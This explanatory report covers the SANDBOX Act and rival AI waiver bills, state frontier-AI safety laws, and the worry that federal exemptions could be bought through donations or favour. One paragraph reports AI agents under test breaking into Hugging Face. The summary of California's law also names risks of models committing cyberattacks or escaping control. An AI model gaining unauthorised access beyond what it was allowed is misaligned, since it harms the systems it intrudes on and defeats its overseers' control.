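# AI company lobbying and the worry that exemptions from safety laws could be bought

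## What are lobbying, regulatory waivers and regulatory sandboxes?

Like firms in most regulated industries, AI companies in the United States lobby the government by paying people to talk to lawmakers and officials about which laws the companies want and which they oppose. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let an AI company apply for a waiver of a federal regulation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could grant the waiver even after the responsible agency had refused it. Critics said companies would be able to buy waivers with donations and favours. Supporters said outdated rules were holding back useful products, and that supervised trials would help Congress decide which rules to change.

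Much of the quarrel turns on a handful of legal terms that are easy to confuse.

### Statutes, rules and guidance

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Congress tends to write statutes in broad terms and leave the detail to agencies, which issue rules (also called regulations) that bind companies just as statutes do. To make or repeal a rule, a federal agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons that will survive a lawsuit. Agencies also issue guidance, a weaker kind of document that explains how they read the law or what they expect of firms, and they can usually withdraw it without that procedure. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance off their websites within a month of President Trump's return to office in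 January 2025.

Lending shows how statutes, rules and guidance fit together. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the lender's reasons. Regulation B, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, specifies what that statement must contain. If an official waived Regulation B for one lender, the statute would still require that lender to give its reasons. Guidance can also matter in practice, because bank supervisors use it when they examine banks. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, has urged the Federal Reserve to make sure that its 2011 guidance on quantitative models does not apply to generative AI.

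Agencies also differ in how closely they answer to the president. Executive agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sit inside cabinet departments, and the president can dismiss their heads at will. Independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have several members who serve fixed terms, and their statutes generally let the president remove a member only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Trump has contested that protection since the first weeks of his second term, and in March 2025 he dismissed two FTC commissioners without alleging any such cause. The distinction matters for any waiver programme run from the White House, because executive agencies already take direction from the president and Congress designed independent ones to keep some distance.

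### Four ways out of a requirement

A company that dislikes a legal requirement can hope for repeal, preemption, a waiver or non-enforcement.

Congress can repeal a statute, and an agency can rescind its own rule. Either step removes the requirement for everyone, so the company that lobbied for the change gains no more legally than a rival that did nothing.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It too benefits a whole industry at once, but it lifts only state requirements, which Congress can choose whether to replace with a federal standard. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill (Hendrix and Lennett, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, 2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later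 preemption draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

A waiver leaves the rule in force and excuses a named party from it for a set time. In 2020, for example, the highway safety agency allowed the robotics company Nuro to put a limited number of driverless delivery vehicles on the road without the mirrors and windscreen that the agency's standards require, while other carmakers still had to comply. Officials need legal authority to grant a waiver, and many statutes don't provide it, which is why Cruz's proposal is a bill.

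Under non-enforcement, a requirement still applies to everyone, but the officials in charge of it decline to act against those who break it. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to hold off enforcing the statute that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and he then extended the order several times. Courts seldom force an agency to bring a case. A company that relies on non-enforcement doesn't have to file an application or meet any conditions, but it has little protection if a later administration decides to enforce the requirement.

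A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products under relaxed rules and closer supervision. It usually combines waivers with conditions that a waiver alone may lack. The firm describes its product and its plan for limiting harm, tries the product on real customers for a fixed period, and reports the results to a regulator who can stop the trial. In return, the regulator learns whether the rule is worth keeping. Britain's sandbox for financial technology, launched in 2016, became the model for later programmes. Wyoming and Arizona brought the idea to the United States, Utah opened a sandbox to all industries in 2021, and more than fifty countries have set them up for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to create sandboxes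 for AI.

Regulatory waivers and sandboxes differ by degree. Cruz's bill would require a firm to report incidents, which is a feature of sandboxes, but the firm's waiver could last ten years with renewals, which is long for an experiment.

### Lobbying and political money

For disclosure purposes, lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence their decisions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that spend more than a modest amount on lobbying to report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress or agencies their lobbyists contacted. They do not have to name the officials or say what they asked for. The Act also covers contact with White House staff, including those at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

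A campaign contribution is money, or something else of value, given to a candidate, party or political committee to influence an election. Federal law limits how much one person may give to a candidate and bars corporations from giving to federal candidates. But a corporation may sponsor a political action committee, or PAC. The PAC collects voluntary contributions from the company's executives, other employees and shareholders, and may generally use them to give each candidate up to $5,000 per election.

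Super PACs, by contrast, are committees that have been free to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections since two court rulings in 2010. Corporations may fund them directly. Super PACs may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them.

Candidates, PACs and super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission and must name donors who give more than $200. But a super PAC's donor may be a nonprofit that does not have to reveal where its own money came from.

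### Which safety laws bind AI developers

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety statute. In January 2026, Kraus counted one major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This was the Take It Down Act, which Cruz steered through the Senate and which deals with sexual images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but that regulation might not come quickly. In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still described a federal government that "grapples with similar questions" to those California had legislated on.

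What binds AI at the federal level is mostly older law for particular sectors:

- In credit, lenders must explain refusals. The US Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing this requirement, which limits the use of AI models that nobody can fully explain.
- In medicine, software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device, and the FDA must clear or approve the riskier products before anyone sells them.
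- On the roads, federal standards prescribe a vehicle's safety equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that transport regulations often assume a human operator.
- Online services aimed at children, and those that know a user is under 13, need a parent's consent before they collect the child's personal data. The FTC enforces this under a 1998 statute and its own rule.

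These requirements apply mainly to whoever uses AI for a regulated purpose, such as a lender or a carmaker. None obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities.

Three states have passed laws aimed at that developer. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws apply to "frontier models", defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

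California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows the common design. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report "critical safety incidents". The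 law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's Attorney General can seek fines.

The main differences lie in timing, deadlines and checks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
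| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only California's law is in force this month. New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of its 1 January deadline, and its Attorney General has announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result.

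None of the three states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The company largely sets its own safety standard, and the state can fine it for breaking that standard or misleading the public about it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the approach has gaps. SB 53 did not cover a hack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called the omission a mistake. Under the law's narrow definitions, unauthorised access counts as a critical incident only if it involves a frontier model's own weights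 (the numbers that make up a trained model) and someone is hurt or killed.

The state laws nevertheless reach well beyond state borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Lawyers disagree about the laws' combined effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Supporters of preemption usually cite such a patchwork as the reason for it.

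Relief from the state laws and a waiver of federal rules are therefore separate. If a large frontier developer also sells an automated lending service, a waiver under the SANDBOX Act might free the service from parts of Regulation B. The developer would still have to meet California's framework and incident-reporting requirements, because the bill gives OSTP no power over state laws. A preemption statute could end the California duties but leave Regulation B unchanged. The one link between the two systems is that all three states allow a developer to meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one.

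The dispute over waivers began at the federal level. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which urged the creation of regulatory sandboxes for AI. On 10 September Cruz unveiled his bill to coincide with a hearing at which OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, said he would support the approach. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, responded that the bill put public safety on the "chopping block" for the sake of "corporate immunity".

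## Which rules could the SANDBOX Act waive, and who would decide?

The SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of almost any federal agency rule. The responsible agency would decide each application first, but the Director of OSTP would make the final decision on any refusal.

### Which rules and which companies

U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) allows waivers of "covered provisions", which include binding rules, guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. The bill takes its definition of "rule" from the Congressional Review Act, the 1996 statute that lets Congress overturn new regulations. That definition excludes little besides rules addressed to one particular company and rules about agencies' internal housekeeping. The bill also covers independent agencies such as the FTC. The OSTP Director, whom the president can dismiss at will, could therefore overrule officials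 whom Congress tried to shield from the president.

The bill's definition covers what agencies write but not what Congress enacts. Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, a law firm's commentary, and Kraus both read it this way. The bill's reach is therefore narrower than some critics have suggested. The Writers Guild of America West, a union of screenwriters, wrote that the bill could arguably apply to any law or regulation that covers an AI company. The definition does, however, include rules that a statute ordered an agency to make. Where Congress left the substance of a protection to such a rule, a waiver could remove most of the protection without changing the statute.

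Almost any company could qualify. The bill defines an AI product as one that uses or contains an AI system "in whole or in part", and it also covers business models and production methods that use AI. A bank, hospital or carmaker of any size could apply as readily as OpenAI, as long as it had a US business or planned to set one up. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, found no apparent limit on how many rules one application could name or how many applications a company could file.

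Developers of frontier models would gain little from waivers covering the models themselves, since no federal rule yet requires them to test for dangerous abilities. They would gain more from waivers when selling those models into regulated markets such as lending or medicine. Even there, Kraus expects the bill to change less than its scope suggests, because the Trump administration has already moved to rescind some rules that companies would target. The administration has also told agencies to plan to revoke ten existing regulations for every new one.

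### From application to ruling

The Director would have a year after enactment to set up the programme, take public comments on criteria for judging risk, and publish the criteria. The bill does not require public comment on individual applications, although agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts.

A company would name each rule it wanted the government to waive or modify and explain why. It would describe the benefits of its product, which could be benefits to consumers but could also be new jobs, progress in AI or greater efficiency in the company's own business. It would list the foreseeable risks, say how it planned to reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks.

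The bill names three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. "Economic damage" covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which seems to exclude ordinary financial losses such as an excessive fee. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not on the list, though officials might treat some cases of either as unfair practices.

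The Director could help a company complete its application, including by pointing out rules that might be eligible for a waiver. The same Director might later hear that company's appeal.

Within 14 days of receiving a completed application, the Director would send it to every agency that implements or enforces one of the rules. The head of each agency would have 90 days to grant or refuse the request, and could ask for one 30-day extension. An agency head who refused would have to explain how the waiver could cause one of the three kinds of harm, how likely that was, and why neither partial approval nor a revised plan would solve the problem. The agency could also recommend changes, which the company would have 60 days to make. The agency would then have up to 60 more days to reconsider.

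If the agency misses its deadline, the Director "shall presume" that its head did not object, and "may proceed with the application". The word "may" leaves the Director a choice, and no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with both the Director and the agency head. Some press accounts therefore overstated the provision slightly when they described it as automatic approval. The bill does not specify what happens if the agency head declines to sign, so a court could treat the signature as a second veto or as a formality.

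A missed deadline would also weaken the agreement. Its terms are supposed to reduce the risks that the agency identified in its written decision, and an agency that never issued one would have identified no risks.

If an agency refused a company's request, the company could appeal to the Director. It would have to answer the agency's objections and describe how it would reduce the risks. The Director would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns, and would have to file a statement of reasons either way. The bill does not require the Director to consult the agency again or defer to its expertise, and it gives the agency no way to appeal the ruling.

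| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Director sends the application to agencies | 14 days | 14 days |
| Agency decides | 90 days | 104 days |
| Agency uses its one extension | 30 days | 134 days |
| Director rules on the appeal | 60 days | 194 days |

The ordinary process could take up to 194 days from a completed application to the Director's ruling. That excludes the time a company takes to write its appeal, for which the bill sets no deadline. A round of recommended changes could add another 120 days. After an approval, the Director would have 45 days to send the company its agreement.

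### Waivers that the Director proposes

Under the bill, the Director could propose waiving any covered rule without waiting for a company to apply, if the Director thought the waiver would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. The proposal would go to the responsible agencies like any other application. If an agency refused, the Director would write a statement answering its objections and then decide whether that statement was good enough, which, as Kraus points out, would in effect let OSTP approve its own appeal.

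The Director would publish an approved waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any company could then apply to use it by signing an agreement and meeting any further requirements the Director set. Because competitors could use it too, the waiver would be closer to suspending a rule for the whole industry than to granting one company a favour. However, the Director could do this without the rulemaking procedure that agencies normally have to follow, and the further requirements could suit some companies better than others.

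### How long a waiver lasts

A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. The Director "shall grant" each renewal unless relevant information or circumstances have changed so much that the company must submit a new or amended application, or unless the company has broken its agreement and cannot put matters right. The company would not have to show that the trial had produced any benefits, and the agency that made the rule would have no formal say.

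During a waiver's term, the Director could revoke it only if the company broke its agreement, and only after giving the company at least 30 days to correct the problem. The bill contains no separate power to revoke a waiver when a product is hurting people. Unless the agreement covered such injuries, a company that kept to its terms could keep its waiver until the next renewal, when the injuries might count as a change of circumstances.

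A company would have to notify the Director and the agency within 72 hours of any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. It would also have to report periodically on how many consumers it had reached and on any unexpected risks. Consumers could read in a public notice that the company was taking part in the programme and, where relevant, that the product was still being tested and might expose them to risks.

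Every year the Director would send Congress a report naming each company with a waiver, listing the rules involved and describing any harm to the public. The programme would end 12 years after it began.

### The yearly list of rules to repeal

Under the bill, temporary waivers could also lead to permanent changes in the rules. Each year, soon after 1 May, the Director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. The Director could add any other covered rule to the list "for any reason", and would also report how often agencies had waived each rule and how often they had refused.

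Congress could then act on some or all of the recommendations through a fast-track resolution. If a committee did not act within ten legislative days, it would lose control of the resolution. The House would debate it for no more than two hours. Both chambers would have to finish within 60 legislative days, and the resolution would go to the president like any other bill.

Kraus reads this procedure as ruling out a filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most legislation. The text prevents senators from filibustering the motion to take up the resolution, but it does not limit Senate debate on the resolution itself, so a minority might still try to delay the final vote.

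Unlike the Congressional Review Act, the fast track would let Congress change old rules as well as recent ones, and amend a rule instead of repealing it. Kraus thinks the bill should do more to encourage amendment. He argues that self-driving cars probably need new standards, and that a process that makes repeal as easy as amendment may leave them with none.

### What would stay in force

A waiver would stop federal agencies from fining a company, suspending its licence or otherwise punishing it for breaking the waived rule, as long as the company kept to its agreement. It could also lift criminal liability, but only for offences that the waiver expressly named. It would not change federal statutes or state laws.

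Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop a harmful practice. The bill does not mention punitive damages. It is unclear how much the right to sue would help when a claim depended on the waived rule, because the company could argue that it had permission to ignore the rule and so had not violated it. A court would have to decide whether the bill's protection for lawsuits defeated that argument.

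Challenging a waiver itself could be harder. The bill lists four decisions that count as "final agency action", the kind of decision that courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act:

- an agency's recorded decision on an application
- the grant of a renewal
- the Director's failure to provide a written agreement
- the revocation of a waiver

The list does not include the Director's ruling on an appeal or the Director's choice to proceed after an agency misses its deadline.

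Courts might still be able to review those rulings despite that omission. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows review of final agency action, and a ruling that ends a process and changes a company's legal duties normally qualifies. The government could reply that Congress listed the decisions courts can review and left out the override. Anyone who sued would also need to show that the waiver had injured them, as in any federal case. Under the bill as drafted, an opponent could therefore be more confident that a court would review an agency's approval than the Director's decision to overrule an agency.

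### An example: refusing credit without a full explanation

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with an AI model whose decisions its staff cannot fully explain. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons for each refusal, and it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. The lender applies for a waiver of this part of the rule, similar to one the US Chamber of Commerce has recommended.

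The Director would send the application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and to any other agency that enforces the rule against that lender. To reject the application, the Bureau would have to base its objection on one of the bill's three kinds of risk. Denying a loan without explanation does not injure anyone physically or damage their property, so the Bureau would probably have to argue that withholding reasons was unfair or deceptive. On appeal, the lender might offer to pay an outside auditor to test the model for discrimination. The Director would then decide whether that offer resolved the Bureau's concern.

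If the lender won a waiver, federal agencies could no longer punish it for failing to meet Regulation B's detailed test of an adequate reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still require the lender to give "specific reasons" for a refusal, though only to applicants who asked, provided it had told them of their right to ask. That Act's ban on discrimination would also remain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require a lender that bases a refusal on a credit score from a credit report to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

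A lender that could not work out why its model had rejected someone would therefore still be breaking the law. The waiver would mainly let the lender argue that a vague explanation, such as a low internal score, was specific enough to satisfy the statute. Regulation B currently rules that argument out. An applicant who disagreed could sue.

A waiver could do much more in children's privacy. The 1998 statute forbids online services to collect children's data in ways that violate the FTC's regulations, and it directs the FTC to require parental consent in those regulations. Because the duty to obtain consent takes effect through the regulations, a company that won a waiver of that part might not need parents' consent at all, even though the statute had not changed. The value of a waiver would depend heavily on how much of a protection Congress had written into the statute itself.

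### Two similar proposals

Congress has considered two other waiver programmes that overlap with Cruz's. One is a section on "AI Innovation Labs" in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) attributes the inclusion of AI in a cryptocurrency bill partly to financial firms increasingly treating digital assets and AI as complementary. The other is the PIONEER Act from Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, which would offer waivers to businesses in every industry, whether or not they used AI.

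The details of the AI labs below come from a substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* that was on Senator Cynthia Lummis's website in July 2026. The version that reached the Senate floor in September may have differed.

| | SANDBOX Act | AI Innovation Labs | PIONEER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Companies that use AI | Firms under six financial regulators | Businesses in any industry |
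| Agency's time to decide | 90 days, plus 30 | 120 days, plus 120 | 180 days, plus 30 |
| If the agency does not decide | Director presumes no objection and may proceed | Automatic approval once an extension runs out | White House office assumes no objection |
| Who can overrule a refusal | OSTP Director | No White House official; the firm may resubmit | Head of the White House regulatory office |
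| Length of waiver | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | At least 1 year, with no stated maximum | 2 years, renewable up to 10 |

Under the CLARITY Act text, a bank or other financial firm could ask its regulator to waive or modify a regulation for an AI project if it proposed another way of meeting the regulation's requirements. The regulator would have to approve the project if the firm showed that it more likely than not met the bill's standards. An application still undecided after the extension would "automatically be deemed approved and effective". Some accounts attributed this automatic approval to Cruz's bill instead.

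In return, the financial regulators would keep some powers that Cruz's bill does not spell out. They could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices, and ask a court to halt a project that put consumers in immediate danger. Their annual reports could not name the firms taking part, but the SANDBOX Act would require the Director to name them. Congress Docket describes a separate House bill, H.R. 4801, which has a similar plan for AI labs and also includes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

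On 31 July 2026, a coalition of 78 civil rights, labour, consumer and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking them to reject the labs (Americans for Financial Reform, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill*, 2026). The groups accepted that AI could reduce costs and help detect fraud, but argued that financial firms were already using it within existing law and did not need exemptions. They warned that AI systems could discriminate against borrowers, freeze accounts unjustly or mislead customers, and that people harmed would have "little to no path for redress".

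The July text lets firms seek relief from regulations if they propose a substitute, and it leaves the statutes in place. The letter's most sweeping claim, that almost any company using AI could request full waivers of civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws, is therefore not supported as stated. The groups' concern about redress has more support, because the section on AI labs lacks the clause in Cruz's bill that protects consumers' lawsuits. That section limits what regulators may enforce but does not expressly take away anyone's right to sue.

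The CLARITY Act also contains a much tighter sandbox, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would run jointly. Only firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue could join. Each commission could approve no more than 20 projects a year, and no firm could take in more than $20 million from customers and investors. Neither the AI labs nor the SANDBOX Act has such fixed limits, although a firm applying to a lab would have to propose limits on its own project.

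Lee's Senate bill, the *PIONEER Act*, is designed more like Cruz's. A new office within the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that reviews agencies' draft rules, would run the programme and hear appeals. A ruling by the ordinary route could take up to 284 days, 90 more than under Cruz's bill, because agencies would have twice as long to decide.

Lee's bill also includes several controls that are missing from the SANDBOX Act. It forbids officials to discriminate unreasonably among applicants. Every agency would need an advisory board that includes members from small businesses. No more than half the members could be from one party, and those with a financial conflict of interest would have to recuse themselves. The office could end a waiver immediately if the company was causing significant harm to public health or safety. The bill also counts rulings on appeal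 as final agency action, but courts could review only whether officials had followed the bill's requirements.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The SANDBOX Act went to Cruz's own committee the day he introduced it and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *SANDBOX Act*. Opponents have kept arguing against it. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) attacked it as an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation.

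Lee introduced the PIONEER Act as S. 3998 on 5 March 2026, and congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* showed no further progress two months later.

The CLARITY Act has come closest to passing. The House approved its version on 17 July 2025, as Bill Sponsor's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* records. On 15 September 2026, a Senate motion to advance the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill is mostly about cryptocurrency, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators view AI waivers.

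The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then will lapse. The House's vote for the CLARITY Act will not carry over. Until January, supporters could try to attach any of these proposals to other legislation. After that, Cruz and Lee, whose Senate terms continue, could reintroduce their bills under new numbers, and the bills would start again in committee.

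## What do critics mean when they say relief could be bought?

The accusation that companies could buy waivers dates from 10 September 2025, the day Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. The technology news site Ars Technica soon covered the reaction, warning in its headline that firms could "bribe Trump to avoid safety laws". Two advocacy groups had issued statements on 10 September, and neither used the word "bribe". Critics have made several complaints about the bill, only some of which concern money.

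### Who said what

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, came closest to saying that relief could be bought. It predicted that chief executives who donated to Trump would face different rules from start-ups. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called the bill a "sweetheart deal" and said companies could ask "their friends in the Trump Administration" for waivers. The group accused the administration of favouring donors, but did not say that anyone would agree to trade a donation for a waiver.

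Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* objected mainly on safety grounds. J.B. Branch, who works on technology for the group, said companies with untested products could get "hall passes" from rules that protect the public. That danger would exist even if officials judged every application honestly. Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner made a similar argument in the Center for American Progress's September 2026 report, describing the promotion of innovation as a guise for deregulation.

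In December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, an alliance of more than 220 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups, sent congressional leaders a letter urging them to reject the bill. The Writers Guild of America West and dozens of other organisations signed it. The signatories complained that agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but not the people a product might harm. The letter links to a web page that tracks gifts between technology companies and the White House, but it does not accuse anyone of selling waivers. Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project also signed, so these groups are allies and their statements are not independent assessments.

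Other critics focused on who would make the decisions. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis works for the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on the executive branch. In The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025), Gyauch-Lewis pointed out that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, had once been chief of staff to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Kratsios also worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, between his two spells in government. The article notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, advising Trump. It also warns that companies could send understaffed agencies more applications than they could review before the deadline. Some of its examples overstate the bill's reach. It suggests that a waiver could free an employer from Title VII,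 the statute against job discrimination, but the bill covers only what agencies write, not statutes.

In his October 2025 essay *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, makes the fullest case that waivers could become political favours. He compares the bill with the review of draft rules by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). When OIRA weakens a rule, a whole industry benefits, so companies tend to lobby it together through trade associations, whereas a waiver benefits one company. Goodwin argues that this adds a new danger, because a president could use waivers for personal gain as well as political advantage. For example, a company might give a large sum to a presidential library fund and expect a waiver later.

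He does not blame Trump alone. In his account, industry groups threatened to use a stricter ozone standard against President Obama in the 2012 election, and the administration dropped the standard in September 2011. But he groups the bill with the exemptions from air pollution standards and tariffs that Trump has already granted. He also contrasts the bill with older waiver systems, such as those at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration, where the agency head decides and the public has some chance to see and comment on requests.

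Critics on the right raised similar worries. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, asked in American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025) whether the public would ever learn why Meta had received a waiver and Anthropic had not. The bill would partly address his concern by requiring the Director to give written reasons for each ruling on an appeal and to name every waiver holder in a yearly report to Congress. Ryan Nabil supports sandboxes in principle, but he warned in the National Taxpayers Union's *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* that without clear criteria for choosing participants, officials could favour "politically connected firms" over those with the most useful products to test.

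Not all Democrats were hostile to the idea. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester told the September hearing that her state, Delaware, had set up an AI sandbox, but she doubted that OSTP was the right place for a federal one, according to FedScoop's *Cruz to introduce proposal for regulatory AI sandbox program within OSTP* (2025).

### Three things "bought" could mean

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might refuse a waiver to the lender discussed earlier, whose AI model nobody can fully explain, and the OSTP Director might then overrule the Bureau on appeal. Someone who says the lender bought its waiver could mean any of three things.

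One meaning is bribery, which requires a bargain. A lobbyist for the lender agrees to make a payment in return for a favourable ruling from an official. The payment might be cash, a job for a relative or a donation to a group the official cares about.

Another is favouritism towards donors. The lender gives $5 million to a super PAC that supports the president's allies, and nobody mentions the appeal. But the Director knows about the donation, or hears of it from White House colleagues, and gives the lender the benefit of the doubt. The Tech Oversight Project fears this kind of favouritism. Goodwin's library example is close to bribery, because the donor expects a waiver in return. Whether it is bribery depends on what the donor and the official intended and what each let the other understand.

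The last is influence through access and expertise, which involves no exchange. The lender's engineers spend months explaining their model to OSTP staff, some of whom used to work in the industry. Groups that represent borrowers don't get a meeting, or don't know there is an appeal. The Director comes to see the problem as the lender does. Gyauch-Lewis's account of Kratsios's career and the coalition's complaint about consultation both point to this kind of influence. It is hard to tell apart from competent government, because officials who regulate AI have to learn about it from the companies that build it.

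Borrowers would be equally exposed in all three cases, but only the first is clearly a crime.

### Why much of it would be legal

The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a federal official with intent to influence an "official act". It is also a crime for an official to corruptly seek or accept such a benefit in return for being influenced. A payment to another person or organisation counts too if it is part of the bargain. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years.

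Prosecutors must prove an actual or intended exchange, which the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2044 Particular Elements* likens to a contract. A pattern of payments and official acts can be enough proof, even without a written agreement or a recording.

The same statute contains a lesser offence, the illegal gratuity, which requires no bargain. It covers a reward given "for or because of" an official act and carries up to two years in prison. It applies to benefits that go to the official personally, and it lacks the bribery provision's words about "any other person or entity". The lender and the Director could both be guilty if the lender thanked the Director with an expensive watch, but probably not if it gave the same amount to an independent library foundation, unless prosecutors could show that they had struck a bargain beforehand.

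The meaning of "official act" matters as much as the exchange. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Governor Robert McDonnell of Virginia and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman who wanted the state's universities to study his company's nutritional supplement. The governor arranged meetings for him, hosted events and contacted other officials. A jury convicted the couple, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the governor's convictions because the trial judge had defined an official act too broadly.

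The Court defines an official act as a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as a lawsuit or an agency's ruling. Setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official does not qualify on its own. Pressing another official to make a particular decision qualifies, as does agreeing to make one, even if the official never follows through.

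A ruling on a waiver application easily meets that definition. If the Director sold a ruling, or if a White House aide took money to lean on the Director, ordinary bribery law would apply. But if the lender paid only for a meeting with the Director, *McDonnell* would probably protect both sides from a bribery charge. Ethics rules also restrict the gifts that OSTP staff may accept from companies seeking decisions from them. Another criminal statute bars executive branch employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake, but it does not cover the president, and past work in an industry does not count as a stake.

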